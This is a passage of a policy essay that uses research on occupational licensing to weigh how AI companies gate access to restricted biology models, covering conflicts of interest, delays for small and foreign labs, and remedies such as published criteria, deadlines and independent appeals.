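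Licences can also discourage people from moving between states. A lawyer who moves 200 miles within Texas keeps the same licence, but one who moves to another state may need a new one. In *Is Occupational Licensing a Barrier to Interstate Migration?* (2020), Johnson and Kleiner studied 22 licensed occupations. After allowing for how often members of each occupation made long moves in general, they found that people in occupations with state-specific examinations moved between states about 7% less than others did. An earlier version of the paper put the gap at 36%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. Occupations with a national examination showed no such gap, which suggests that incompatible state rules caused it.

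*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) combined such effects into a single estimate for occupations that some states license and others do not. Licensing raised wages by about 15% and cut employment by about 29%. Customers valued the licensed service more, which offset about 80% of the price increase. Workers' higher wages covered only about 60% of the cost of the training the law required. Overall, licensing reduced the value that workers and customers got from an occupation by about 12%, and workers bore 70% of the loss.

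Licensing may exist to benefit established workers even though workers as a group lose most from it. Workers whom the law exempted from the extra training get the higher wage without the training costs that newcomers pay.

These estimates apply only in part to AI. Kleiner and Soltas infer the quality of a service from what customers will pay for it, and customers do not pay extra to protect strangers from an epidemic. If a credential requirement prevented an epidemic, their method would miss nearly all of the benefit. The wage findings also apply poorly, because a biologist with access to Mythos 5.2 does not become a scarce worker who can charge 18% more. Approved laboratories gain time, and with it patents, publications and grants that might have gone to somebody else. The findings on labour supply and moves between states are more relevant, since they show that people give up or stay where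 they are when a requirement is burdensome or applies in only one place.

### How a formal requirement can let people in

Redbird (2017) disagrees with most of this research. *The New Closed Shop?* followed about 300 occupations over 30 years, as different states licensed them at different times. Redbird found that licensing did not raise wages and that more people entered the occupations afterwards, especially from groups that had historically been excluded. She attributes this to licences replacing informal ways of getting in. Where employers used to hire their friends' children, someone without connections can now read the requirements, take a course and sit an examination.

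Redbird's study covers far more occupations and years than most, so it is a serious challenge to the usual view that licensing restricts entry and raises pay. Part of the disagreement may come from the data. Broad census occupations can mix licensed and unlicensed jobs, which would hide some of the effect on pay. Border comparisons can overstate how much licensing restricts entry, because workers may cross into the state that doesn't require a licence. Redbird also found that quality stagnated under licensing, so her results do not support the claim that licences improve the work.

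Blair and Chung found another benefit in *Job Market Signaling through Occupational Licensing* (2018). Pay gaps by race and sex were smaller among licensed workers than among unlicensed ones. Black men gained particularly from licences that are closed to people with serious criminal convictions, probably because employers who didn't know an applicant's record had been guessing it from race and could now rely on the licence instead. The same rule harms anyone who does have such a conviction, however old it is.

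These studies suggest comparing a credential requirement for AI access with how the company would otherwise decide who gets access. If everyone could otherwise use the model, a requirement can only keep people out. But if the company would otherwise pick partners it already knows, a published requirement could let in a virologist in Nairobi whom nobody at the company has met. A recognised biosafety certificate might also help a scientist from an unfamiliar university whose application a reviewer would otherwise judge by the institution's name.

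### Who got the restricted models first

The first customers for GPT-Rosalind included Amgen and Moderna. Yunyun Wang, who leads OpenAI's life-sciences products, said the company limited access to get the most use from the model while reducing misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*. Testing new safeguards on a few firms that have lawyers and security staff is reasonable. But those firms already had the most resources, and organisations outside the United States had to wait nearly five months for access, from 16 April to 11 September.

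A delay like that can matter in a race for a patent. Suppose a French start-up and an American drug company begin looking for the same protein on the same day. The search takes 12 months without the model and 8 months with it. If the American company has the model from the start and the start-up gets it after five months, the start-up will finish about seven weeks later. Seven weeks is a short time in developing a medicine, but the patent normally goes to whoever files first.

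How much outsiders lose depends on how much better the restricted model is than the ones they can use. OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4, a general model, on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research skills such as searching the literature and planning experiments. By that measure, outsiders lost nothing on the other five. They may have lost more in gene therapy. When GPT-Rosalind had ten attempts at predicting what unpublished RNA sequences do, its best answer ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts.

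Anthropic likewise began with American organisations when it released Mythos 5.1 in September. The US government had cut off foreign users only three months earlier, so the restriction may have had more to do with politics than with any preference for American customers, but either way it initially shut out laboratories in other countries.

People on individual plans are in a weaker position than any of these organisations. A biologist who pays for a personal Claude subscription cannot get access to Mythos by paying more, because Anthropic issues its biology grants to organisations. The discounted subscriptions that Anthropic announced in August also depend on affiliation. To qualify, a scientist must be a principal investigator (the head of a research group) or the equivalent at an academic or non-profit institution, and can then add other researchers in the lab. Anthropic's *Claude Team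 plan for scientists* has a minimum of one seat, so a professor working alone can sign up. A doctoral student needs a supervisor to sign up, and the five-person vaccine start-up does not qualify because it is a business.

Scientists without a post therefore get neither the discount nor the best model. Still, the discount helps academic laboratories that could not pay full price, which is evidence that Anthropic does not look after only its largest customers. Any researcher can also apply for up to $50,000 of credits per project, but the credits do not remove the restrictions on biology.

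Small laboratories may also have too few people to separate duties as OpenAI asks. Such a rule should be judged by whether it reduces misuse at the organisation that has to follow it. Phishing-resistant logins are cheap and protect a small firm as much as a large one. Splitting duties among five people who share an office protects much less, and a small firm might do better to have an outsider read its logs every month.

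None of this shows that capture has occurred. The dental board's members earned money from the service they were protecting, and the complaints they acted on were mostly about price. Nobody has produced similar evidence about an AI company. Unlike the dental board, AI companies also have a reason to grant access, because they lose a sale whenever they reject an honest laboratory. That incentive is weakest for small customers, who bring in little money, and could disappear if the applicant is a competitor.

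An AI company such as Anthropic or OpenAI could help outsiders judge whether it treats applicants fairly by publishing how many applications it approves and how long decisions take, broken down by country and size of organisation. A lower approval rate for small firms would not prove bias, since their security may be weaker. But if a start-up waited three months for permission that a drug company got in a week for similar work, the AI company would need to explain the difference.

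### When the gatekeeper does its own biology

Anthropic has built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, confirmed this to Reuters, whose report Ya Libnan carried as *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026). In June he had said that Anthropic would do preclinical work, the research that comes before trials in people, on diseases that drug companies find financially unattractive. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, sits on Anthropic's board.

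Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), published on 27 October, described partnerships with six organisations, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. Anthropic had also started its own drug discovery, including programmes for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. It believes the best way to find out what slows drug development is to "get deeply involved in real drug programs" (quoted in Udinmwen, *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, 2026).

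This work may well make Claude more useful to other scientists. But some of the biologists who need Anthropic's approval study the same problems as its own staff. Anthropic also learns what they are doing, because a laboratory must describe its project to apply for a High-risk Use grant. Anthropic could learn what a rival plans to try next even from an application it rejects.

Two people familiar with Anthropic's biology work told Reuters that the company faces a trust problem, because customers may worry about what it will learn from their competing work. The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reports that many companies are wary of trusting the big AI developers, which want more data from industries such as biotechnology to improve their models.

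Anthropic's scientists can also use the model before anyone else. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, they had it design proteins to bind three targets from competitions run by Adaptyv Bio. Anthropic reported that the model's designs bound ten times as tightly as the best competition entries. For one target, a Nipah virus protein, the comparison covered only entries aimed at the same part of the protein, and an entry aimed at another part did about as well. The test was a fair way to measure the model, but a company that entered an open contest with a model its rivals could not use for the same work would have a large advantage.

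*Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Reuters it is not "competing with pharma and biotech companies". A spokesperson added that the biology laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery. Deutscher thinks Anthropic may license its discoveries to drug companies instead of selling medicines itself. Anthropic could point out that it sells its models to many of the biggest drug companies, and that mistreating one of them would put the others off.

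The answer is convincing for common diseases, where a company needs billions of dollars and years of trials to bring a drug to market. Anthropic has not attempted a trial in people. The answer is less convincing for the diseases Anthropic has chosen. When drug companies neglect a rare form of muscular dystrophy, the people who still study it often work in university groups or with patients' charities. They care about patents, credit and funding too, and they are less able than Bristol Myers Squibb to protest a slow decision.

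There is no evidence that Anthropic has delayed a competitor's application or used anything it learned from one. But Kennedy's reasoning about the dentists applies even if Anthropic never intends to do either. A reviewer who has lunch with the in-house muscular dystrophy team might honestly think that another group's project adds little. Anthropic could reduce this risk at little expense by keeping applications away from its own biologists and sending any that overlap with their work to someone outside the company.

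### Remedies that regulators already use

Publishing the criteria for access would help most with the least effort. Anthropic's guide for cybersecurity applicants already lists which proofs the company accepts and what a small firm can offer instead, and its biology programme could have a similar list. If Redbird is right, this would help people without contacts most. To stop requirements from piling up, an AI company could also let each one expire after a year unless it can explain the requirement's value. Colorado introduced this idea for state agencies in 1976 with a "sunset" law, which ends an agency unless the legislature renews it.

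Deadlines are also common in licensing. Under the European Union's 2006 directive on services, a business that gets no answer in time can normally treat its application as approved, although governments may make exceptions in the public interest. Automatic approval would be reckless for access to AI help with dangerous viruses. An AI company that misses a deadline could instead have to send the application to a senior reviewer and explain the delay to the applicant.

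A scientist who loses access to a model with no equivalent should be able to appeal. Anthropic's rules for its free research credits call the judges' decisions "final and binding" (Anthropic), which is acceptable for a prize but not for this kind of access. Even people whom the US government bars from handling dangerous pathogens can appeal in writing, so security concerns do not rule out appeals. A company may fear that explaining a refusal would help attackers get past the next check. British immigration courts face a similar problem with secret intelligence, and they let a security-cleared lawyer see the evidence on behalf of the person appealing. An AI company could give the applicant a summary and show the full reasons only to whoever reviews the appeal.

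The reviewer should not work for the company. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users of online platforms can take disputes about removed posts and suspended accounts to certified independent bodies, although the decisions of those bodies are not binding. The dental case sets a stricter standard. To count as active supervision, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, a supervisor must:

- examine the substance of the decision, as well as the procedure;
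- have the power to veto or change it;
- actually make a decision, since the mere possibility of supervision is not enough;
- not be active in the market.

These rules are a good test of whether outside review is real, although they do not bind AI companies. The US government's help in designing Anthropic's biology programme would not be enough to meet them. A small panel of retired or non-competing scientists could meet them if Anthropic agreed to follow the panel's decisions on appeals.

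If companies recognised each other's checks, a scientist would not have to prove the same facts several times. Johnson and Kleiner found that lawyers moved between states more often after states agreed to accept each other's licences. But shared approval also spreads mistakes. In the United States, people who used fake diplomas to get multistate nursing licences could work in other states too. Companies could limit the damage by sharing verified facts, such as a scientist's current job, and each deciding for itself whether a project was acceptable.

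Scientists without an institution need someone to vouch for them. ELIXIR lets a confirmed researcher do this for access to genetic data, and Anthropic's subscription for scientists lets the head of a laboratory add its members. An AI company could also let scientific societies and community laboratories sponsor an independent biologist for one project and read the project's logs. If a university could lose access for all its staff because of one outsider, it would sponsor no outsiders. A sponsor who risked losing only the right to sponsor others would have less reason to turn strangers away, but also less reason to check them thoroughly. This lighter penalty therefore suits protein design better than work on dangerous viruses.
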